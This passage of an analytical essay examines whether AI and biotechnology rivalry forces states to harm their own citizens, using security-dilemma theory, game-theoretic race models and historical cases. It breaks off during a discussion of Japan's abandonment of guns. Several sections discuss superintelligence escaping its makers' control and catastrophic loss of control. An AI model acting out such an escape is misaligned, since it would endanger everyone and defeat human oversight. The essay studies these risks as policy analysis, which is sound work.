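# The technological security dilemma: does rivalry in AI and biotechnology force states to harm their own citizens?

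## The argument that rivalry forces states to harm their own people

The technological security dilemma is the argument that a state facing a serious rival must push technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology as far as they will go, even where they harm its own citizens, because a rival with fewer scruples will otherwise pull ahead and dominate it. Robert Bellafiore (2025), research manager at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, named the argument in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins*, an essay for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. ("Slop" is slang for the low-quality text and images that AI systems produce in bulk.) He applies the argument to the United States and China.

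If Bellafiore is right, much of ordinary politics about technology is irrelevant. A legislature that learned chatbots were leaving schoolchildren unable to write an essay would still be wrong to slow them down. His argument extends an older idea from the study of international relations that holds only under certain conditions.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond and all end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, as the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* recounts. Herz started from anarchy, meaning that no higher authority protects the parties. People in that position have to worry about attack or subjection, so they gather power. Their neighbours then have more to fear and gather power too. This can happen even if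 nobody is greedy or cruel. Herz meant the idea to cover every kind of power, and groups and individuals as well as states, so extending it from weapons to technology is a smaller step than it may seem.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield made a similar argument in *History and Human Relations* (1951) but was more pessimistic. He saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would ever overcome their mutual suspicion, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear age. Butterfield thought that a government knows its own intentions but forgets that its neighbour does not know them, so it mistakes the neighbour's fear for hostility.

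Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, both want to avoid war. A cannot be sure of B, so it buys tanks, intending to use them only if B invades. B can see the tanks but cannot tell what they are for, so it buys tanks too. A knows that its own purchase was defensive, so it starts to wonder why B is arming. After a few rounds, both have spent money they would rather have spent on something else, and any border incident is more dangerous because two large armies now face each other. Yet if A had bought nothing, it would have been unprotected against a neighbour whose intentions it could not know.

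In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is severe at some times and almost absent at others. The first is the balance between offence and defence, or whether it is easier to take a neighbour's territory than to hold one's own. Jervis suggested expressing this as the amount a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces capable of attack. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Tanks, unlike fortresses, can be used to invade as well as to defend, and they look the same in either case.

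A simple calculation, not Jervis's own, shows how much an arms race depends on both the relative cost of offence and defence and whether states can tell them apart. Suppose state A spends an extra $1 billion on arms that could serve either purpose, and each side must spend r dollars to offset each dollar the other spends. B responds with r billion, A responds with r² billion, and total spending is 1 + r + r² + … billion. If r is one half, the total approaches $2 billion and the race peters out. If r is 2, successive rounds cost 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion, and only exhaustion or war ends the race. If A had instead bought fortresses, and B could recognise them as fortresses, B would have had nothing to offset.

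Two variables with two values each make four possible worlds, which Jervis described roughly as follows.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive arms | Doubly dangerous: protecting oneself means threatening others, and striking first pays | A dilemma exists, but both sides can be reasonably secure at once |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma as such, though aggression may pay; an attacker's purchases give warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

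Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 European governments expected whoever attacked first and hardest to win, but then found that machine guns and trenches favored defenders.

Montgomery (2006) later argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a defensive advantage can make reassurance harder. When defence has the advantage, every kind of state acquires defensive arms, so observers can't infer a state's motives from them, and a state that wants to prove its good faith has to make large and risky concessions. On his account, states can safely show that they mean no harm only where observers can tell offensive from defensive arms and neither has the advantage. He developed the argument through three cases: the Anglo-German naval race and the arms reductions of Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

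AI's offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart, which is the second of Jervis's variables. A system that finds holes in software so that its owner can patch them will find the same holes for an attacker, and a data centre looks much the same from a satellite whatever is running inside. It is harder to say whether AI favours offence or defence, the first variable, and the answer may well differ between, for example, cyberattack and missile defence.

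Several writers have nonetheless applied the security dilemma to AI as though the answer were known. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a downward spiral in which warnings about AI are ignored because any slowdown by the United States could let China quickly overtake it. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, in a book published after Kissinger's death, predicted a "security dilemma of existential nature" as states rush to be first with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that the three simply assume such a system would decide contests between states, and that their account contradicts itself.

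### Bellafiore's extension

In all of these versions the danger to a country's people comes from abroad, or from a machine that escapes everyone's control. Bellafiore is interested in what the race does at home even when the machines work as intended. His reasoning breaks down into five steps:

1. Rivalry between states drives innovation.
2. The side with the better technology gains the upper hand, economically and geopolitically at first and militarily later on.
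3. A state that declines to compete will therefore fall under the power of one that did not decline.
4. The technologies in question can damage the people of the state that develops them.
5. The state must accept that damage, since the only alternative is subjection.

To support the first step, he points to the early computers of the Second World War (the American ENIAC and the British Colossus), the race to the Moon, and SEMATECH, the consortium that American chipmakers set up with their government in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were beating them. These cases show that rivalry speeds up invention, but they give less support to the next two steps. ENIAC came into service only after the war had ended. Japan was an ally, and although American chipmakers stood to lose their markets, nobody in Washington thought that a Japanese lead in memory chips would result in Japan ruling the United States.

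The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. Bellafiore likens the state that holds back to an armoured knight facing a musket, but the comparison fits only if the gap is so wide that the weaker side cannot really fight. A state that adds six months of testing before it releases a new AI model is not obviously in that position, since it may be six months behind but still have the same nuclear submarines. It would be dominated only if a small lead grew into a large one, or if AI gave the first state to have it something that made older weapons useless. Either might be true, but neither follows from the general observation that better technology is an advantage. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an American advisory body, offers only that observation when it remarks that countries ahead in innovation "tend to win actual wars". The usual historical example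 is the contrast between Japan and China in the nineteenth century. Domination can also mean something milder than conquest. *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, in The New Atlantis, is concerned with which countries will set the world's norms for altering human genes.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a race is under way and doubt that voluntary pauses could change it. But they expect that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project before it was finished. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If they are right, racing ahead may be dangerous as well as falling behind, so the original security dilemma recurs within the new one and "advance to the utmost" no longer looks like the safe choice.

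In the fourth step, Bellafiore lists the harms, starting with economic instability and job loss in the short term. The longer-term harms are social fracture, the loss of certain human skills and of agency, the undermining of traditions, and a state with more power over its own people. He says AI in particular could bring mass unemployment, a retreat into "delusional virtuality", and helplessness among those who can no longer function without ChatGPT. He grants that technology has improved human life in countless ways, and he treats AI's harms as speculation. But he reasons that America would still have to accelerate even if every one of them came about.

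Evidence about harm therefore does not refute the argument's conclusion that states should accelerate. If studies found that AI left workers and children no worse off, the conclusion would still hold, but there would be no dilemma because accelerating would not harm them. Evidence of serious harm would make the conclusion more painful to act on.

A stronger state differs from the other items on the list because it can erode the freedom a country is trying to protect. A country might lose jobs, stay free and judge the result worthwhile. The New Atlantis summed up one horn of the dilemma as winning "by embracing technologies that make us more like our enemy". Bellafiore's fears about a Chinese-run world include automated predictive policing, the end of individual privacy, and a global social credit system that cuts people off from their bank accounts. If the United States kept its lead by building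 much the same apparatus for domestic use, it would remain independent but lose a large part of what made independence worth having, and the fifth step would fail on its own terms.

Another weakness of the fifth step is that it leaves out the middle ground, where nearly all actual policies fall. Bellafiore defines the dilemma as a choice between pursuing technology "to the utmost" and refusing it, which lets an adversary surpass the state. But a government can buy AI for codebreaking and keep it out of primary schools, and many of the harms on the list come from consumer products, while the military advantage presumably comes from other uses. A serious reply is that consumer and military uses are hard to separate in practice, because the same general-purpose models serve both and the revenue from selling chatbots to the public helps pay for the research and the chips. How far that reply holds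 has to be determined case by case. Where it fails, citizens don't have to put up with harmful consumer products to keep China from winning.

### Butler's valley and the advocates of racing

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025) opens with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who in an 1863 letter to an editor proposed, half in irony, war to the death against machines. His later novel *Erewhon* imagined a people who had taken that advice. According to the passage the essay reprints, Butler had to hide the Erewhonians in a remote valley to make the story plausible, because anywhere else a less cautious neighbour would have conquered them. A novelist's choice of setting is not evidence about states, but it does isolate the condition on which the whole argument depends, which is that a people can safely give up machines only if nobody who kept them can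 reach it.

Bellafiore then turns to people with a stake in the present race. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. Bellafiore cites *The Technological Republic*, which Karp wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, for the claim that America's adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates". But he applies the claim more broadly than the
book does. The original sentence concerns technologies with critical military and national security applications, which include a targeting system but not obviously a consumer writing app. Elsewhere in the book, Karp and Zamiska (2025) call for closer collaboration between the state and the technology sector so that the United States and its allies keep an advantage that will constrain their adversaries, but a government could accept both arguments and still regulate the writing app.

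The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both think that AI will be good for Americans, but Bellafiore argues that their strategic reasoning hardly depends on their being right about that. Andreessen believes that AI will save the world, but also that it could become a means of authoritarian control, depending on whether the West or China comes to dominate. Altman, writing in the Washington Post, contrasted a democratic vision of AI with an authoritarian one and declared that "there is no third option". If the only alternative is Chinese rule, the case for racing holds however bad AI turns out to be for the people who live with it.

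Bellafiore also warns readers against dismissing the two as self-interested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* does make that charge. It recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and soon to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full page of the Washington Post the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration to tell the new president that America must win the "AI War", and it observes that the people who promote this story benefit from it. Bellafiore is right that an argument does not become invalid because somebody profits from it. But the second and third steps are factual claims about what China is doing and what a lead would be worth, and the interests of the people vouching for them are a reason to want independent evidence.

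### What is new, and what only sounds similar

In Jervis's dilemma, the danger comes from the rival. Two states' tanks threaten each other, but if neither state ever fires, the damage at home is mostly wasted money. In Bellafiore's version, a state's own policy is a second source of danger. A policy could protect people entirely from foreign domination and still deprive them of their jobs, skills or liberties.

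A similar idea appeared earlier in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on how competition affects risk, which observes that technological arms races often press governments into taking risks with their own citizens as well as with their adversaries'. Its opening example comes from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test, and the Americans went ahead partly for fear of a German bomb. Such an accident would kill everyone, rivals included, whereas the harms Bellafiore describes are mostly local and can occur even when the technology works as its makers intended.

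The British scholar Barry Buzan described a related problem in *People, States and Fear* (1983). Alongside the security dilemma, he identified a "defence dilemma", in which the military means that a state acquires for protection endanger the people they protect. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because a war fought with them might destroy the country they were defending. A ruinous arms budget is a milder one. Bellafiore's argument is similar but concerns civilian technology in everyday use. A missile does most of its harm to its owner's citizens if deterrence fails, whereas an AI tutor, if it stops children learning, harms them even in peacetime.

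Michael Brenes and Van Jackson, two American critics of the rivalry with China, describe another way that rivalry hurts a country's own people. In their account, as the Sinica Podcast presents it, the harm comes through politics and budgets. Dissent and Chinese Americans come under suspicion, and public money moves from social welfare to defence. None of this requires new technology, so if a country becomes less free during a technological race, that alone doesn't show that the technology is the cause.

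Two other dilemmas with similar names are security dilemmas of Jervis's type, between states, and neither requires a government to harm its own citizens. In 2020, Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson described a "technology security dilemma" between the United States and China, which depend on each other for components and networks. Each side's efforts to reduce that dependence look to the other like preparation for conflict. Ziyuan Wang (2025) describes a digital security dilemma over data. Governments fear that rivals will use control of cross-border data flows for subversion, so one state's tighter rules at home can alarm another.

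Bellafiore also departs from the older theory in describing the adversary. Herz and Butterfield described frightened parties, neither of which had to want the other's ruin. In Bellafiore's version, the adversary is "without the same concern for its people, or for yours", and its victory would be a nightmare. If China's leaders do seek to dominate, the United States faces an aggressor rather than a security dilemma, which leaves little room for reassurance. If they are mostly afraid of falling behind, restraint on both sides would spare both populations, and the claim that a state *must* race looks much weaker. It also matters whether each side would race whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma) or would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same (a trust dilemma).

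The argument needs particular answers to three questions, and it fails if any one of them comes out the wrong way.

1. Does holding back lead to domination? The useful comparison is with a state that goes somewhat slower, or stays out of some uses, since few governments propose to give up AI or biotechnology altogether.

2. Does advancing harm citizens? The harm has to come from the technology, and not from a recession or from the politics of rivalry, and it has to be bad enough to set against a loss of security.

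3. Can the harm be avoided without losing ground? A rule, design choice or delay that protects people and costs a few weeks, or costs nothing, would leave a state free to advance and to look after its citizens as well, even if the answer to both of the other questions is yes.

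## What game models say about whether states are trapped

Whether a state loses by holding back depends partly on what its rival does. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, and a very small game can show what must be true for Bellafiore's conclusion to follow.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back in some technology. If both hold back, each scores 0. If both race, neither gains on the other and both suffer the domestic harm, h, so each scores −h. A state that races alone wins an advantage worth L but still harms its own people, so it scores L − h. A state that holds back alone escapes the harm but falls under its rival's power and scores −D.

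If one state expects the other to hold back, racing earns it L − h instead of 0, which is better if h is smaller than L. If it expects the other to race, racing earns it −h instead of −D, which is better if h is smaller than D. So racing is dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does, only if h is smaller than both L and D. Bellafiore weighs the harm against subjection (D) but not against L, because he assumes the rival is racing.

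The cases below set L at 4 and D at 6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Domestic harm | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| h = 5 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −6 | Do whatever the rival does |
| h = 7 | 0 | −3 | −7 | −6 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

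A harm of 2 produces a prisoner's dilemma, which is the trap Bellafiore describes. Both states race and get −2, although both would prefer 0. Neither can do better by stopping alone, because it would then get −6.

At 5, a state no longer gains by racing alone, so mutual restraint would last. The game becomes a trust dilemma, because mutual racing would last too: a state that stopped alone would drop from −5 to −6. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, since it loses one point if it races while its rival holds back, and also one point if it holds back while its rival races.

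At a harm of 7, the technology does more damage than subjection would, and a state should leave it alone even if its rival does not. Grace (2026) argues roughly this for AI in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, saying that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. In the game, Bellafiore's conclusion survives all the harms on his list only if their total is less than L and D.

The harm must also be net of the technology's benefits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race of many rounds that initially poses no dilemma, because two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn 1. The experiment then adds a private risk of losing everything, which builds up with unsafe play. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect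 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Below that, both players benefit from racing, and Andreessen and Altman presumably believe that the real race is like this.

### What a safeguard may cost

Governments seldom face an all-or-nothing choice between racing and holding back. Suppose that both states are racing and one considers a safeguard, such as a testing period for new models or a limit on children's use of chatbots. The safeguard prevents harm a, but it raises the probability that the state falls behind and suffers a loss of D by p. The expected loss from the safeguard is therefore pD, and the safeguard is worth adopting if a > pD. If a = 1.5 and D = 6, this is true for any p below 0.25.

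This condition also applies in the prisoner's dilemma. A state with a harm of 2 should keep racing, but it should also adopt the safeguard and cut the harm to 0.5, provided that p, the added chance of falling behind, is under one in four. Whether the state is trapped therefore depends on how much safeguards slow it down. Even if subjection were ten times as bad, with D at 60 instead of 6, the state should still adopt the safeguard if p were under 2.5 per cent. That limit would probably rule out a year-long halt to training new models, but it could still allow keeping chatbots out of primary schools.

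Some safeguards leave a state worse off if it adopts them alone but better off if its rival adopts them too. At p = 0.4, a state that adopts this safeguard alone gains 1.5 and loses 2.4. If both states adopt it and slow down equally, neither falls behind, and each is better off by 1.5. So a state that would lose by adopting a safeguard alone has a reason to negotiate joint adoption.

### Harm that crosses borders

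The discussion so far has assumed that a state that holds back spares its own people. That is reasonable for a harm such as lost skills, but some dangers from technology cross borders. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mentions two laboratory accidents that show the difference. Anthrax from the Soviet weapons programme killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, whereas the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which seems likely to have come from a laboratory, spread between countries.

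Suppose one racing state is enough to inflict the harm on both. A state that holds back alone now scores −D − h, because it falls behind and still suffers the harm. If its rival races, it therefore does better to race too, however large h is. At h = 7, where a state previously did best to hold back whatever its rival did, it now faces a trust dilemma, scoring −3 if it races alone, −7 if both race, and −13 if it holds back alone.

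*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a stronger version for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and calls it the "cancellation effect". If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, each state counts the same harm whether it moves first or waits, so the harm cancels out of its decision. A state then prefers a slim chance of controlling the technology to no chance. One remedy in the model is private liability, which makes the racer itself pay for unsafe deployment.

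Domestic harm of the kind Bellafiore describes already works like private liability, because it falls mostly on the state that races. A government that expects its rival to race anyway therefore has a stronger selfish reason to avoid leaving its own schoolchildren helpless than to avoid a disaster that would kill everybody. But the risk of disaster cancels out of that government's decision only if one racing state creates as much risk as two. If two create more, a state that holds back still lowers its own risk.

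*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a race with shared harm. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c.

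Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, while accelerating also lowers its payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution is stable once both have settled on it, as in the trust dilemma. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so c = 1 gives the prisoner's dilemma and c = 2 gives the trust dilemma. If caution hardly affected the odds, with x at 0.45, the gain would shrink to 0.4. The term 0.5 − x has the same role as p in the safeguard condition, and here too the result depends on how much speed a country gives up by being careful.

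*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses the same comparison as a probability of disaster. In its model, whichever side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) loses control of it with probability q, which is a catastrophe for both. If winning is worth W and catastrophe does harm C, building it while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if q is below W/(W + C). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and above it the race is a trust dilemma. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race because it covers only the case where the rival has paused.

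### How much safety racing states give up

In other models, everyone races, and the question is how careful they will be. In the earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works; otherwise there is a disaster, and every team scores 0. A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

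In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also accepts slightly more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one time in n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

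For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A government that shared Bellafiore's view of a Chinese victory would be near the top of the enmity scale, where competitors take the fewest precautions.

These teams become less safe as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams have the most to gain from cutting back on safety when they know their capabilities are nearly equal.

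That last result depends partly on the assumption that the team in front always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a contest in which luck also matters. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. Under their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, and as m approaches zero both states choose full safety, because sacrificing it would barely improve their chances. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high, since a state that can see it is far behind may stop competing. In the example they plot, secrecy becomes safer once m exceeds 6.

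Bellafiore's argument requires that a small lead can decide the contest, and decisiveness is a precise way to state that assumption. If he is right, these models also imply that the race will be reckless. Otherwise, a state can be careful without giving up its chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The case fits the prediction that a state takes risks when it is unsure of its rival's strength and fears it is behind. But the researchers chose only four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap with secret or public knowledge. The cases show how the mechanism could work, but they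 don't test whether it usually does.

How a lagging state behaves also depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model behind the draft paper that opens with Teller's calculation, a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will gamble on an unsafe version, since that is its only way to win. In the same model, making a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy more powerful and dangerous versions that they would otherwise have left alone. Safeguards may therefore remove less harm than expected, and at worst they increase the total risk.

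### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that a rival with nuclear weapons would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. They add that a system able to overwhelm the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely.

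That last danger is a domestic harm, and it is among the worst on Bellafiore's list. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, once all three dangers are counted against racing, both the United States and China would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and each would build it only if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table, read the usual way, swaps the scores for racing alone and holding back alone, but their text makes the intended order clear.) Under those scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that verification, meaning how each side checks that the other is keeping its word, could be far from perfect and still suffice.

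Game models also show how a state that cares only about survival could decide to join the race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. But if inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the same reasoning would lead the United States to abstain, without any change in its values.

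*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race or pause, and works out when a moratorium is in a state's own interest. This depends on the gap in capability between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and the uncertainty about the technology.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. A state that races might lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They also claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that it is mainly Americans who say it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, wrongly believing that China is racing would make no difference, because racing would be the best choice anyway. In a trust dilemma, that mistake could start the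 race, since Beijing would have reason to race if it believed that Washington already was.

### The realist reply

Realist scholars of international relations hold that states put survival above everything else because nobody will rescue them. The realist case for racing is that survival outweighs any harm at home, and that a state can't rely on a rival's promises if it can't check them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is. In this model, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so each state reduces its work on safety to the minimum. This conclusion depends mostly on what the equation counts as security. It has no term for damage at home, so a pause that reduces capability can't make a state more secure if its rival keeps going.

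A better version of the realist case allows that harm matters but makes D, the cost of subjection, very large. Suppose D rises from 6 to 60 in the trust dilemma, with h still at 5 and L at 4. Racing by mistake still loses a state only 1, but holding back by mistake now loses it 55, so it should hold back only if it is more than 98 per cent sure that its rival will too. This is formally still a trust dilemma, but in practice few governments would be that sure of an adversary, and both would race.

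Katzke and Futerman get one in nine because they score mutual racing (1) almost as low as holding back alone (0). They can defend this for superintelligence, since on their assumptions a race may well end in war or loss of control. It is much harder to defend for unemployment, loneliness and lost skills, because most people would rather live in an independent country with those problems than in a conquered one without them. For the milder harms on Bellafiore's list, then, the realist has the stronger argument about stopping altogether, and a state that wants to protect its citizens has to turn to safeguards with a low p.

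The second part of the realist case is about cheating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, thinks any treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy and a state only months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a state can build and leave unused while threatening to retaliate. If the first superintelligence takes effect as soon as somebody switches it on, other states have no time to retaliate.

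Retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if the states play repeatedly. With h at 2, a state that breaks a truce gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival races from then on. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average if, after each round, another is more likely than not. Abraham and colleagues studied a repeated race that ends when somebody develops AGI. They found cooperation easier to sustain if that is unlikely to happen in any one round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Competition over ordinary AI products has no obvious last round, so a truce is easier to sustain there than in a race to superintelligence. In both cases, states can retaliate only if they detect the cheating.

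Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but whatever else they see may help its enemies. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. It is worst for a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike (Jervis's second variable) and which is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might escape the problem, because it would need enormous, visible data centres and because nobody depends on it yet. They are pessimistic about AI in general, which causes most of the harms in Bellafiore's essay, and say that arms control for it is unlikely to succeed.

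Rendall and colleagues doubt that verification would work indefinitely, even for superintelligence, because better algorithms will probably let people build it on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research that one country does and then gives away. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. A method of keeping AI under control could spread in the same way. American strategists would have no comparable reason to share a way to keep Chinese teenagers from becoming dependent on chatbots, even though it would benefit China.

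### Payoffs and the people who receive them

The results of all these models depend on payoffs chosen by the modeller. There is no common unit for adding up lost jobs, weakened skills and lost sovereignty, and a modeller who makes D large or h small will find a prisoner's dilemma. Small changes in set-up can also reverse a result. Repeated play helps states cooperate in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but makes cooperation harder in Root's (2026), also for RAND. Root's paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other, and mutual sabotage is the outcome of the basic version. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding the accumulated risk of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. The models help identify which quantity an argument depends on, but p and D have to come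 from other kinds of evidence.

Nearly all of these models also treat a state as a single actor with one set of interests. In practice, companies do most of the racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms raises both the speed and the risk. Two governments could therefore both want restraint and still see their companies race, unless they changed those companies' incentives.

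The people who gain from a race may also be different from those it harms. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying for a race with China to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. Suppose the harm to the public is 5, which makes the game a trust dilemma, but the officials and executives who set policy feel only 2 of it because their jobs are safe and their children have tutors. For them the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so they will race even if the rival is holding back. If voters could make them take the other 3 into account, they would hold back as long as they trusted the rival to do the same.

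## What history shows about states that held back and states that raced

Nobody can measure in advance what a state would lose by holding back in AI, but earlier rivalries show what happened to states that held back and to the citizens of states that raced. Bellafiore's second and third steps are claims about that history.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in 2015 that would explain why such states lose out. He was writing about technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars who study single inventions tend to reject that view because they find people arguing and making choices about them. Dafoe accepts that a community can adopt a machine, redesign it or ban it. But he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that technology opens the door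 and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a community needs resources and has to survive its neighbours, so if one group adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy it or lose ground.

Governments usually respond to this pressure before a war exposes their weaknesses, so competition can shape a country's choices even in decades when nobody attacks it.

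The mechanism describes patterns across many societies over long periods, so it can't predict what will follow from one government's decision. It is weaker where military competition is weaker, and Dafoe thinks such competition has declined a lot in modern times. It applies only to technologies that give their users an advantage over others, which many consumer products don't. It can also work against harmful technologies as well as for useful ones. Dafoe's thesis adds a further test, whether a civilisation can last in its natural environment, which a society that wins its wars may still fail. By the same reasoning, a technology that left most people helpless would weaken the state that adopted it.

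### Japan's guns

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets there in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied and improved them, and armies used them heavily in the civil wars of the next few decades. The wars ended under the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868.

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan was unique in giving up guns. In his account, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews, the Japanese abandoned them after 1637 and managed without them for over 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin offered this as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. The historian Watt (1979), reviewing the book in *A Giant Step Back*, praised the storytelling but could not see how it proved Perrin's further claim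 that a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life.

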